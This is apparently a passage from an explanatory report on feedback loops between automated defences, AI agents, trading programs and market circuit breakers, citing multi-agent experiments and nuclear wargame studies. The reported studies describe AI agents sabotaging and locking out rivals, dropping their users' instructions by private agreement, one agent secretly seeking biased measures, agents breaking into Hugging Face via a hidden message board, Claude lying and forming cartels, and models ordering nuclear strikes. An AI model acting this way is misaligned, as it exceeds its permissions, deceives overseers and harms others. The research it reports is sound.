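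Whether a defending agent would learn this depends on how its designers score it. In a made-up example, the agent loses a point for every hour of disruption. If it blocks an attack, the disruption lasts four hours. If it disables the attacking machines, the disruption lasts one hour, but half the time the attacker returns a few days later and causes another eight hours of disruption. Striking back therefore loses the agent five points on average (1 + 0.5 × 8), compared with four for blocking. An agent whose score covers the following week will learn to block, but one whose score stops at the end of each incident will learn to strike back, because the later attack counts as a new incident. Neither score includes damage to the innocent owner of a hijacked machine, so neither agent would learn to avoid it.

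Capable defenders would also have options besides blocking and striking. Li and Zhu (2025), in *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience*, describe an agent that finds an intruder and considers letting the intrusion continue inside a controlled part of the network, where the agent can study what the intruder is after. This keeps the attacker busy without touching anyone else's machines. Li and Zhu analyse attacker and defender as two learning processes joined by feedback, and use game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, to look for designs in which the contest settles down. Their work shows that designers can take the other side's reactions into account, which weakens SIPRI's argument as a prediction, though the argument still holds as a warning about agents that developers train one incident at a time.

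### The security dilemma and the "flash war"

Political scientists have studied how defences alarm others for much longer than computer scientists have. Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) is the classic account of how measures one state takes for its own safety often make other states less safe. If those states respond in kind, everyone may end up worse off even though nobody wanted to attack. Jervis argued that how severe the dilemma is depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether observers can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. The danger is greatest when attack is easier and the preparations look alike. A state can protect itself without frightening its neighbours when defence is easier and looks different from attack.

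Defensive and offensive actions are hard to tell apart in computer networks. Ben Buchanan points out in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) that a state may need to break into a rival's network to find out what attacks the rival is preparing. If the rival discovers the intruder, it cannot easily know whether the intruder came to watch or to sabotage, since the same access allows both.

Jervis wrote about governments, which usually have days or years to respond, and Richardson's arms race equations also describe a slow build-up. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a defence analyst and former US Army Ranger, discusses the danger of a "flash war", a military counterpart to the flash crash. Autonomous weapons might react to one another within seconds and start or widen a conflict before anyone can intervene. Financial regulators can pause trading for everyone, but Scharre notes that no equivalent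 authority can make all sides in a war pause.

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer made the idea more precise by imagining two hostile swarms of armed drones operating close together in a crisis. An attack could destroy a swarm within seconds, so each side would feel pressure to let its drones respond without waiting for an order. A malfunction, or sunlight mistaken for a rocket's flame, might then start a battle. The two sides would presumably keep their control software secret from each other, so they could not test the swarms together, and each would know its own response factor in the earlier models but not the product of the two.

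*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes a fictional story in which leaders who want to appear tough program "red lines" into their drone fleets. One fleet crosses a line, the automatic response crosses a more serious line set by the other side, and the exchange grows into a war that kills almost everyone. The leaders could loosen the rules, but each fears looking weak. The story is fiction, so it isn't evidence that such a war is likely, but it illustrates a reason to automate retaliation other than speed. A threat that nobody can call off is more believable than one that depends on a leader's nerve. Owners of guardian AIs would have this reason only if they also wanted to deter someone.

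Military defences have reacted to one another in combat, even on the same side. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraq fired a missile at a group of allied warships that included the battleship USS Missouri. According to a US Defense Department report, the Missouri protected itself with chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that confuses a missile's radar. A few miles away, the frigate USS Jarrett had its close-range gun set to find targets automatically. The gun locked on to the chaff and fired, and four rounds hit the Missouri, injuring nobody.

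Twelve years later, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the plane as a radar-homing missile. Within days, another Patriot battery's radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot's instruments warned him that an air defence system was targeting him, and he fired a missile at the radar. Human involvement did not prevent either mistake. The Patriot's crew had accepted the computer's classification of the Tornado, and the F-16's pilot made the decision to fire.

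These incidents are the closest known cases to the flash war, and each ended after one shot or burst, partly because a gun like the Jarrett's fires at an incoming object and not at whoever launched it. Even a hostile navy has little cause for alarm when such a gun destroys a missile in flight, so the response does not normally raise the other side's measure of danger. In the swarms that Altmann and Sauer describe, by contrast, shooting at the threat means shooting at the other side's weapons, which gives that side reason to shoot back. Jervis's distinction between defence that others can recognise and defence that looks like attack therefore applies to machines too. The distinction is less clear-cut for guardians on a network, because software may classify even a plain refusal to connect as hostile, as the laboratory's software did in the hospital example.

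### The record of restraint in cyberspace

The record of two decades of hacking between hostile states suggests that cyber operations don't readily set off spirals of escalation. In *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (2019), Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen examined 272 known operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016 and found that most drew no cyber response within a year and that the responses were usually mild. The count leaves out operations that remain secret, but it probably misses few major escalations, because those would be hard to hide.

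States have even used cyberattacks to avoid more serious conflict. In June 2019, Iran shot down a US surveillance drone. President Trump called off an air strike at a late stage, and US forces reportedly attacked Iranian computer systems instead. The exchange did not lead to war. This is only one episode, but it is evidence against the idea that cyberattacks always escalate a conflict.

Public opinion may help explain the restraint. In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider described attacks on the United States to samples of Americans, varying the means of attack but keeping the damage the same. People were less willing to support military retaliation for a cyberattack than for an attack with conventional or nuclear weapons. Generals and presidents might react differently from the public, but elected leaders have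 reason to care what voters will support.

Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan give more practical explanations in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (2019). A government that wants to retaliate may have no suitable cyber operation ready, because breaking into a particular foreign system can take months of preparation. Even a prepared attack may fail or do little. Using it also reveals the method, so the other side can repair the weakness, and the government may lose a valuable source of intelligence. Most cyberattacks do too little damage to justify bombing in response.

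Together, these studies make a strong case that cyber conflict does not naturally escalate out of control. One objection is that people made nearly all the decisions in the record, so it reveals little about machines. One way to test this objection is to ask which causes of restraint would remain if software made the decisions.

Most cyberattacks would still have limited effects under automation, because the effects depend on the targets and not on whether a person or a machine gives the order. Weak responses tend to keep the loop gain low, but this would be less reassuring if machines could exchange thousands of them before anyone noticed.

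The public's reluctance would not carry over to software by itself, because a program treats cyberattacks as less or more serious than bombs only if its designers build that in. Likewise, an automated defender would hold back to keep a method secret only if its score or rules valued secrecy. Software would also lack a president's habit of waiting for advisers to establish who was responsible.

AI is most clearly weakening the restraint that comes from having no attack prepared. In *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived*, Google reports that attackers now use AI systems to examine software updates, work out which flaw each update repairs, and build an attack on machines that have not yet installed it, all without human involvement. Google sells defences against such attacks, so it has a commercial interest in raising alarm about them. The method also works best against whoever has been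 slow to update, whereas retaliation usually requires access to a particular target. Even so, a state with such tools would more often have an attack ready to use.

The reply is right that the record can't simply be applied to machines, but it does not show that machines would escalate. Software has no reputation to defend and does not get angry, unless it has learned to imitate people who do. People would still decide what it may do on its own. Some evidence does come from machines. Automatic blocking has been common for more than 20 years on networks that constantly exchange traffic, and the known harms are mostly lost connections like those the Tor relays suffered. Most of these defences act only on their own network's traffic. The restraint in the record is therefore better evidence about defences that block than about defences with authority to strike back, which have been too rare to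 leave much of a record.

### How much of the response is automatic in 2026

There seems to be no reliable figure for the share of security responses that machines carry out without a person's approval. Ordinary intrusion-prevention software has long been able to end a connection, slow down a type of traffic, move a suspect computer to an isolated part of the network, or have a firewall block an address. Administrators usually choose for each type of alert whether the software should act or only report. Many products also have a trial mode that records what they would have done.

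AI agents extend this in both judgement and scope. Lazer, Aryal and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity*, describe systems that connect warning signs from different sources and start to contain an attack in near real time. They link rapid adoption to a worldwide shortage of almost four million security workers. They grade AI systems from 0, for a program that only answers requests, to 4, for an agent that plans, acts and learns continuously, and rate level 4 as very high risk and hard to audit. But many of the tools they cover are assistants that sort alerts and support human investigators. Argos, for example, writes readable rules for detecting anomalies but does not act on what it finds.

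Some of the most useful automation carries little risk of provoking anyone. The defensive products Google promotes include software that finds and repairs flaws in a customer's own programs. However fast it happens, fixing a flaw gives other defences no sign of danger to respond to. Google's claim that people are too slow to defend against automated attacks is therefore compatible with considerable caution about active defence, because speed is needed mainly for repair and containment, and neither requires a counterattack.

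A common recommendation is to keep a person in charge of more drastic steps. Li and Zhu propose that an agent handle routine incidents alone and pass ambiguous or high-impact ones, such as a suspected break-in to an essential system, to human staff. The rule is sensible for a single decision, but a loop can consist entirely of routine ones, so an agent that judges each step separately could go through most of an escalation without asking anyone. In the hospital example, every tightening of the limit on outside requests would have counted as minor, and only the final disconnection would have reached a person.

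AI agents may also create new links between defences because they investigate more actively than traditional monitors, which compare traffic with fixed limits. Lazer and colleagues describe agents that follow up a warning by extending their monitoring to related users and machines and retrieving further records. If the trail led into another organisation's systems, its defences might interpret the queries as an intruder exploring the network. The survey also reports a proposal by Oesch and co-authors to give separate agents narrow parts of the defence, such as detection, response or recovery, because narrow agents have fewer possible actions and are simpler to train. This resembles the case for dividing the prevention of catastrophes among several guardians. Lazer and colleagues list cascading failures among the systemic risks of AI agents, so they do not assume that individually safe agents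 are safe together.

No documented case appears to show two AI-run defences escalating against each other, in cyberspace or in war. This is some evidence that such escalation is not yet common or severe, because an incident that closed hospitals or sank ships would have attracted investigators. It is weak evidence about smaller incidents, because companies rarely publish their security logs and armed forces publish even less. Each side's records would also show an outside attack followed by a successful defence, so only someone who compared both sets could recognise that the systems were provoking each other.

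Tests could reveal what the logs do not show, but they would have to put different developers' agents in the same environment. SIPRI found in 2025 that most safety evaluations still took place within individual AI laboratories, and that no framework required or enabled the laboratories to test how their agents behave with one another's. Until such tests are routine, the lack of a documented case will be partly due to how few people can look for one.

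## Do today's AI agents escalate against one another?

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, published in August 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, includes an experiment in which three copies of one of the company's own models fought over a piece of software. It appears to be the most direct test so far of escalation between capable AI systems.

### Three agents and one program

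Each copy worked on its own machine, with instructions to convert a Python program on a fourth machine to another language. The researchers gave each copy a different target language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript, and did not mention the other copies. They watched for four hours and ran 120 episodes for each model. The idea came from behaviour Anthropic had seen in real use.

Whenever one agent deployed its version, it displaced the others' work. With every model tested, the agents soon treated this as deliberate interference and began to guard their own work and sabotage everyone else's. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote programs that kept shutting down whatever a rival had started, and disguised code as another agent's. Their methods grew more aggressive as the conflict went on, so this counts as escalation in the sense used here. Some agents had in effect built small automated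 defensive systems, because their programs looked for rival software and shut it down without further instruction from the agents that wrote them.

Anthropic sorted the runs into four kinds. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one refused to go on, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to stop, while the rest never settled. With Mythos 5, one of the most capable models in the test, 98 per cent of runs (about 118 of 120) ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unresolved when time ran out. Runs with Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview mostly settled within two hours.

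In many of the truces, the agents worked out that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. They left explanations and apologies in the shared files, removed their hostile code and asked for a person to decide. A phone call between the two duty engineers in the hospital example would have achieved roughly the same result.

The truce rate does not show how the agents reached a truce. The two Mythos models often locked the other agents out first, and only later restored their access and negotiated. Anthropic concludes that models that are better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better at coordinating, and can use force sooner. A temporary lockout delays work on a software project. If a guardian AI locked out other guardians, they could not watch for the catastrophes assigned to them until it restored their access.

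Some of the truces also had drawbacks. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to measure how fast the program ran in each language and keep the fastest, and the losing agents gave up what their users had asked for. That was a sensible way to end a pointless fight, but it meant the agents decided among themselves whose instructions to drop. In one of these runs, the Rust agent's private reasoning shows it looking for measures that would seem neutral but would probably favour Rust.

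Anthropic tested only identical copies of its own models, so the experiment does not show how agents from rival companies would treat one another. The company also has a commercial interest in its newer models looking better than its older ones. But it reports unflattering behaviour by all of them, which makes the finding that they escalated more credible.

### A flooded queue and other shared mistakes

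Agents can also harm one another without treating anyone as an opponent. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents submitted jobs to a system that could handle only a limited number. When they had no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

Sending requests more often helps an agent only if the others don't do the same. If ten agents each go from one request a second to 30, each still accounts for a tenth of the requests, but the system has to handle 300 a second instead of ten. The result looks like escalation, though Anthropic does not report whether the agents raised their rates in response to one another. They may have made the same mistake independently at the same time.

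The second explanation is plausible because copies of one model behave very similarly. In an early version of a test in which agents built a computer game together, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate lines of work the same name. In a repeated game where each player could cooperate or cheat, the agents all adopted the same strategy and cheated in the same round, which lowered everyone's score. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, since they will have different histories and developers, but still to behave more alike than people would in the same situation.

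Better communication is an obvious remedy, and Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents can agree on rules, but its other tests give reasons for caution. In one, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew pointed to the wrong choice, and the decisive facts were scattered among individual members. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents were right about 85 per cent of the time, and groups of the other models only 17 to 36 per cent. The agents could talk freely, but they either failed to mention what only they knew or did not press the point once a consensus had formed.

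Another test measured how well an agent coped with a source that sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy in choosing routes fell to 62 per cent, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85 per cent. Guardians would need both skills, because a pandemic guardian that had disconnected a laboratory would have to volunteer its reason, and the cyberattack guardian would have to judge whether the message was genuine. Anthropic points out that making agents more trusting or more sceptical helps with one problem and worsens the other.

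### Language models in a simulated market

The trading programs of 2010 followed fixed rules. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, studied what might happen if language models made the decisions. They first asked three models what they would do with 300 shares in various situations, some including an unconfirmed report that the company was under investigation. Then they simulated a market with hundreds of traders that acted on those answers.

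After the report, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold everything every time, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 77 per cent of cases. The models differed more when only the price had changed. Luna did nothing, while DeepSeek usually sold after a steep fall if its shares were already worth less than it had paid. Gemini sometimes sold in that position too, but it often bought more if it had only just bought.

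These habits determined how each model affected the market. The simulated share was worth $100, and other traders bought whenever the price fell below that, which pushed it back up. Each language-model trader made a decision every four minutes. Wang and Saxena ran each setting 50 times and counted a fall of at least 5 per cent as a flash crash. After a fake report, 100 DeepSeek traders caused a crash in 2 per cent of runs. The rate rose to 30 per cent with 150 traders and 92 per cent with 200. With 300 or more traders, the market crashed in every run, whichever of the three models made the decisions.

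This crash happened because all the traders responded to the same report within four minutes. A second test, with no fake report, produced a feedback loop instead. An ordinary large sale lowered the price by 2.6 per cent, which the market could absorb. But DeepSeek traders sold because the price had fallen, and their sales lowered it further, much as portfolio insurance did in 1987. With 300 of them, the sale became a flash crash in 94 per cent of runs. It took 800 Gemini traders to reach a similar rate, 92 per cent. Luna traders, which could start a crash in the first test, did not worsen the fall in this one.

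In a third test, a much larger sale caused a fall like the one in 2010, and the traders could only deepen it or leave it unchanged. The table shows the average maximum fall with 400 DeepSeek traders and the effect of two safeguards that work outside the language model.

| | Fake report | Ordinary large sale | Crash like 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No language-model traders | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 traders, no safeguards | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
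| 400 traders, hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| 400 traders, automatic freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The hard limits capped how much each trader could hold and stopped it from trading once it had lost 3 per cent. They removed the feedback in the third test, but 6 per cent of the fake-report runs still crashed because the traders sold before they had lost anything. The automatic freeze blocked new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall, without input from the model. It worked in all three tests, but caused some needless halts in calm hours. A simulated version of the pause that US exchanges apply to individual large shares was much less effective, and never started in 300 fake-report runs with 200 or 400 traders.

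When the hard limit made traders sell their shares at a 3 per cent loss instead of merely stopping, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. The rule was meant to protect each investor, but it caused a threshold cascade, in which the first sales pushed other traders past their own limits, and those traders' sales pushed the next ones past theirs.

Faster decisions deepened the fall in the third test, from 17.3 to 35.9 per cent when 400 DeepSeek traders decided every minute instead of every four. Spreading out the decisions helped. When each trader had its own cycle of between one and ten minutes, 400 traders crashed the market after a fake report in only 13 per cent of runs, though 600 still did so in 97 per cent. Mixing the three models offered little protection from the report because all three reacted to it in much the same way.

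The simulated market was about as deep as the market for a thinly traded share, and most of its traders used recorded answers instead of querying a model each time. To check this shortcut, Wang and Saxena had Luna make live decisions for every trader in the ten minutes after the report. The market crashed in 9 of 10 runs with 200 traders and in all 5 runs with 400, as predicted from the recorded answers. In a market five times deeper, a crash required about 1,500 traders. The US broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts traded by AI agents in September 2026, but those accounts would behave like the simulated crowd only if they held the same share and used the same model.

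Wang and Saxena also showed the models four real hoaxes. All three models sold everything, every time, on a fake company press release from 2000. They differed over a 2013 message from a news agency's hacked account and a 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon. Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions on these two, nearly always because the news was unconfirmed, while DeepSeek and Gemini sold at least 90 per cent of the time, with one exception. Gemini sold in only 28 per cent of cases when the 2013 message had its original wording, which named Barack Obama, compared with 96 per cent when the message said "the President" instead. It had apparently recognised a famous hoax without learning to doubt a similar one. A guardian trained on past false alarms could likewise fail to doubt a new one.

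### Simulated nuclear crises

Crisis simulations come closest to testing the "flash war" experimentally, because each side can treat the other's moves as threats. In an early study, Rivera and co-authors (2024) had language models play invented nations. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results: most models escalated, some fell into arms races, and in rare cases the games ended in nuclear use. A policy brief on the study from Stanford's AI research institute, HAI, calls the escalation difficult to predict. The models are now several generations old, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

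In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games, against each other or a copy of themselves. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

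According to King's College London, where Payne works, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons (smaller ones for use against military targets) in 95 per cent of the games. Three games reached all-out nuclear war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing badly. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 per cent of all choices.

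Payne examined 268 moves at the nuclear level, from alerts upwards, and found that the opponent de-escalated after only 25 per cent of them. After nuclear use or anything more severe, the figure was 18 per cent. These rates suggest that the agents react strongly to one another, but they cannot be used to calculate a loop gain, because an opponent that does not de-escalate may hold steady rather than escalate.

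Recognising the danger did not reliably prevent escalation. In a game between two copies of Claude, one wrote that they were in "an extremely dangerous escalatory spiral" and then ordered a large nuclear strike, reasoning that backing down would encourage other rivals. In another game, Claude recognised that each side might be mistaking defensive preparations for an attack, and it de-escalated.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. Without one, it was usually restrained and lost every contest with another model. With one, it used nuclear weapons every time and won 75 per cent of its contests. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so time pressure may not be the only cause. Still, a safety test without a deadline could have given a false impression of this model.

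The most specific criticism concerns accidents. To imitate the confusion of war, Payne's software sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more severe one. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, an online forum post, objects that these accidents could only escalate. They affected 5 to 15 per cent of nuclear-level moves and happened 46 times in the 21 games. They caused two of the three all-out wars, after GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme. In the earlier two-guardian model, they would be a steady outside push. Real defences suffer false alarms, so including accidents was reasonable, but they make the games a poor measure of how far the models would have gone on their own. The accidents do not explain why the models never chose concessions, which were available at any time.

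Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue more broadly that such games provide information about language models but not about how people behave in a crisis. This objection matters to a military planner, but much less to anyone asking what machines would do if given the authority. Panda and Reddie also offer a plausible explanation for the results. Published writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, with little on how to accept defeat or end a war. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while their private doubts rarely reach the public texts that models learn from. If this is right, guardians trained on the same texts could inherit the same bias, and developers could try to correct it.

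Later studies show that results depend heavily on how researchers pose the question. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a single move in a board game. Their side had nuclear weapons, the opponent could not retaliate, and their leaders expected them to win. The instructions, in English, did not mention civilians or ethics. GPT-5.2 launched in every run, even when it was winning comfortably. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs when it was winning, but in none when the instructions were in Japanese. Telling it to do all its reasoning in English raised the rate from 40 to 93 per cent.

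Jensen and colleagues gave eight models 151 crisis and arms-control scenarios, with many variations, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. The model that chose nuclear use most often did so in 1.9 per cent of answers. The answers were also unstable. When the researchers asked the same question five times, changing only the order of the options, all five answers agreed for just 43 per cent of the escalation questions.

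GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies. It chose nuclear use in at most 1.9 per cent of answers to Jensen and colleagues' escalation questions, in 17 per cent of Payne's games without a deadline, in all his games with a deadline, and in every English run of Touchent's board game. These figures measure different things, since a long game offers many chances to use a weapon and a single question only one. It would still be a mistake to call the model either peaceful or warlike. Only Payne's study had two models responding to each other over many turns, so the other studies cannot confirm or refute his finding that threats provoke counter-threats.

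### A loop that stopped by itself

Some runaway loops are less dramatic than they seem. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes two weeks in February 2026 when 20 researchers tried to make AI agents misbehave. The agents had email accounts, long-term memory and control of their own virtual machines. Two of the agents seemed to be answering each other endlessly, and the alarmed owner shut one down. It later emerged that a person had been prompting them every few messages.

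The researchers then tried to create such a loop on purpose. They told two agents, Ash and Flux, to answer each other's messages with a comment and a further question. The exchange lasted about an hour before the agents switched off the scheduled tasks that kept it going. By then they had moved on to designing rules for working together. Like the servers that trade error messages, the agents replied without escalating, but they were able to end the exchange, which the servers were not.

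Simpler programs that the agents left behind were harder to stop. When a researcher asked Ash to keep checking a file that each check would alter, Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. When asked about doing the same for ten files, Ash correctly listed the problems, including wasted resources, but left the two programs running. An agent that can judge when to end a loop may therefore still hand the work to a program that can't. The agents in Anthropic's experiment did something similar when they automated their attacks on rival software.

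Agents can also cause harm by cooperating. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and coordinated through a hidden message board. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that some agents justified continuing the attack by pointing out that other agents were doing it, so misconduct spread through imitation rather than retaliation.

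### What carries over to guardians

Much of the conflict in these experiments came from the instructions. Anthropic's three agents could not all succeed, and Payne's games always had a winner and a loser. Such tests show what agents do once they are in conflict, but not how often conflict would arise. Guardians would have compatible tasks most of the time, although the pandemic and cyberattack guardians in the earlier example could not both carry out their plans for the same laboratory computer. The queue and the simulated market are more worrying because no instruction set those agents against one another. They did harm only because they shared something with limited capacity.

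Using identical copies could make the results look better or worse than they would with guardians from different developers. Copies may find a truce more easily, because each can guess what another would accept, but they may also make the same mistake at the same moment. In Payne's games, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns, while two copies of Claude turned to nuclear weapons by the fourth turn and finished by the seventh. Each model played only one game against its own copy, so either result could be chance. The market simulation suggests that using different models helps only if they respond differently. Three models from different companies still crashed the market when they all sold on the same news.

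The agents that moved the program began defending their work within a few hours, even though they had no duty to protect anything. A guardian would have a stronger reason to resist. An agent loses very little by giving up on Rust, but one responsible for preventing a pandemic might treat being locked out as part of the emergency. But a guardian's designers could tell it about the other guardians in advance and forbid it to disable them, whereas Anthropic's agents discovered their rivals by accident.

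None of the four endings in Anthropic's experiment would guarantee safety if the agents were guardians. Force would leave one guardian in charge, with the concentrated power that dividing the guardians was supposed to prevent. Passivity would leave some catastrophes unguarded against, and so might a truce like the one in the speed contest, where the losers abandoned their tasks. The most reassuring endings, in which the agents undid the damage and called for a person, depend on somebody being available to answer.

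Training an agent to stand up to others may make it more aggressive. Anderson describes how Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents and to run a business. In a simulated competition between companies, Claude then lied, threatened rivals and formed illegal cartels. The behaviour disappeared in Opus 4.8, after Anthropic removed both kinds of training, so it is unclear how much the defensive training contributed. Guardians would need some training of this sort, because an attacker could otherwise talk them into standing down.

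## How do market circuit breakers work, and do they help?

Exchanges have used rules to interrupt trading since 1988, so they have decades of experience with stopping automated systems that are reacting to one another. The first American circuit breakers followed the crash of October 1987. According to Charles Schwab's *What Are Stock Market Circuit Breakers?*, they stopped trading for an hour if the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 250 points in a day, and for two hours if it fell 400. The current rules include separate safeguards for the whole share market, single shares and futures.

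### The American rules

A market-wide halt depends on how far the S&P 500 index has fallen since the previous day's close. NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) lists three levels:

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Length of halt | When the rule applies |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | At least 15 minutes | 9:30 a.m. to 3:25 p.m. |
| 13% | At least 15 minutes | 9:30 a.m. to 3:25 p.m. |
| 20% | Rest of the day | Any time |

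On 9 March 2020, for example, the previous close was 2,972.37, so the first halt would come at 2,764.30 and the second at 2,585.96. Each can happen only once a day. If prices recover after the first halt and are then down 7 per cent again, trading continues unless the fall reaches 13 per cent. Both halts cover every US share exchange and the options markets.

Individual shares have their own safeguard, called limit up-limit down (LULD), which the exchanges proposed in 2011 in response to the flash crash. It sets a band around each share's price and forbids trades outside it. The middle of the band is generally the average price over the last five minutes, so the band moves with the share's price. For large, heavily traded shares priced above $3, the band extends 5 per cent either way, according to Cboe's *Limit Up/Down FAQ*. For most other shares above $3 it extends 10 per cent, and cheaper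 shares have wider bands.

Suppose a large company's shares have traded at an average of $25.00 over the past five minutes. The bands are then $23.75 and $26.25, as in an example on the LULD Plan website. At 10:00:00 a burst of selling uses up the waiting buy orders, and the cheapest offer to sell drops to $23.75. Sellers can't go any lower. If buyers take all the offers at $23.75 within 15 seconds, or the sellers withdraw them, trading carries on as usual. This filter lets a brief mistake pass without a pause. In this case the offers remain, so at 10:00:15 the exchange that lists the share declares a five-minute pause. Traders send in orders for a reopening auction, and the exchange looks for the price at which the most shares can change hands:

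| Price | Shares that buyers want | Shares that sellers offer | Shares that can trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| $23.00 | 50,000 | 14,000 | 14,000 |
| $23.50 | 38,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| $24.00 | 30,000 | 32,000 | 30,000 |
| $24.50 | 12,000 | 45,000 | 12,000 |

Shortly after 10:05 the share reopens at $24.00, with new bands at $22.80 and $25.20. If the orders had been too lopsided for an auction, the exchange could have extended the pause by five minutes. The lower band now blocks trades like those in 2010, when market orders executed at stub quotes of one cent because there were no other bids left.

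Trading in S&P 500 futures halts when the share market halts. The futures also have price limits. When the main contract is down by 7 per cent, the exchange rejects offers to sell at a lower price, but CME Group's *S&P 500 Price Limits* explains that trading can continue within the limit. Overnight, when the main share market is closed, index futures can move at most 7 per cent in either direction. They also pause for two minutes after a move of more than 3.5 per cent within an hour, according to WealthCharts, a trading software company. Another CME safeguard, velocity logic, monitors much shorter intervals, closer in length to the five-second pause of 2010.

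A price limit can easily be mistaken for a trading halt. On 23 November 2026, Nasdaq-100 futures jumped 7 per cent just before the share market opened, on news that Nvidia's chief executive was returning. CoinGape's *Nasdaq Halts Futures Trading After 7% Surge, Stocks Surge at Market Open* (2026) describes this as a halt, but CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers* states that the market stays open at the overnight limit. The S&P 500 ended the day up 5.34 per cent, but a rise of any size could not have triggered a market-wide halt, because those rules apply only to falls.

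### What a halt is supposed to do

According to a notice in the Federal Register (2020), market-wide halts are meant to slow extreme price movements when a decline may be about to exhaust liquidity. They might do this partly by giving buyers time to return. In 2010 many firms needed minutes to decide whether to trade again, while the programs that were still selling needed only a fraction of a second. A halt stops such programs from selling while firms decide.

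A halt also gives people time to check information. Fifteen minutes may be enough to phone a company about an alarming press release or find out whether a data feed has failed. This helps most when the alarm is false. If a war has really broken out, checking the news will confirm that prices should be lower.

The third purpose is to break the loop between machines. A halt interrupts the loop, but the loop ends only if something changes before trading resumes. In the earlier example of portfolio insurance, the selling died out only if there were enough buyers to keep the loop gain below 1. A halt that brings those buyers back can therefore end the loop. If no buyers come back, the programs will resume with the same loop gain and any unfinished sales.

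On the New York Stock Exchange, traders place and cancel more orders during halts in single shares. But that doesn't show that prices end up better than they would have been without the halt, which is much harder to establish. Halts happen on the worst days, so a simple comparison with ordinary days will make them look harmful. Comparing prices before and after a halt can make the halt look more helpful than it was, because some sudden falls reverse on their own.

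### The halts of March 2020

Until 2020, the market-wide breaker had stopped trading on only one day, 27 October 1997. Trading halted for half an hour after the Dow fell 350 points. When it resumed, the index fell another 200 points in about 25 minutes, reaching the second threshold of 550 points, and the market closed early. A fall of only 7.2 per cent was enough to trigger both halts because the exchange had set the thresholds in points and share prices had risen a great deal since. Regulators later switched to percentages.

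On 9 March 2020, as the coronavirus spread and oil prices collapsed, the S&P 500 fell 7 per cent within minutes of the opening, which halted trading. Texas Public Radio (2020) reported that trading resumed about 15 minutes later. The same thing happened on 12 and 16 March, almost as soon as the market opened, and on 18 March at about 1 p.m.

The index closed below the level at which trading had stopped on the first three of those days, down 7.6, 9.5 and 12.0 per cent. On 18 March it recovered somewhat and closed down 5.2 per cent. It did not reach the second threshold of 13 per cent on any of the four days. A halt therefore doesn't reliably mark the bottom of a fall or inevitably lead to a second halt. The figures can't show much more than that, because the economy was shutting down, which at least partly justified lower prices, and governments and central banks were announcing emergency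 measures throughout the month.

A working group of exchanges and trading firms studied the four halts and concluded that they had calmed the market without causing harm. Its members had the best data, but they were not disinterested, because they had designed or operated the system. The SEC made the rules permanent in March 2022. MIT Sloan reports that Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, questioned whether the market had needed so many pauses while it was absorbing a major economic shock.

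### Selling before the halt

Chen's doubts are about the "magnet effect". If traders expect a halt, they may rush to sell before it, and their sales bring the halt closer. The breaker is then part of a positive feedback loop.

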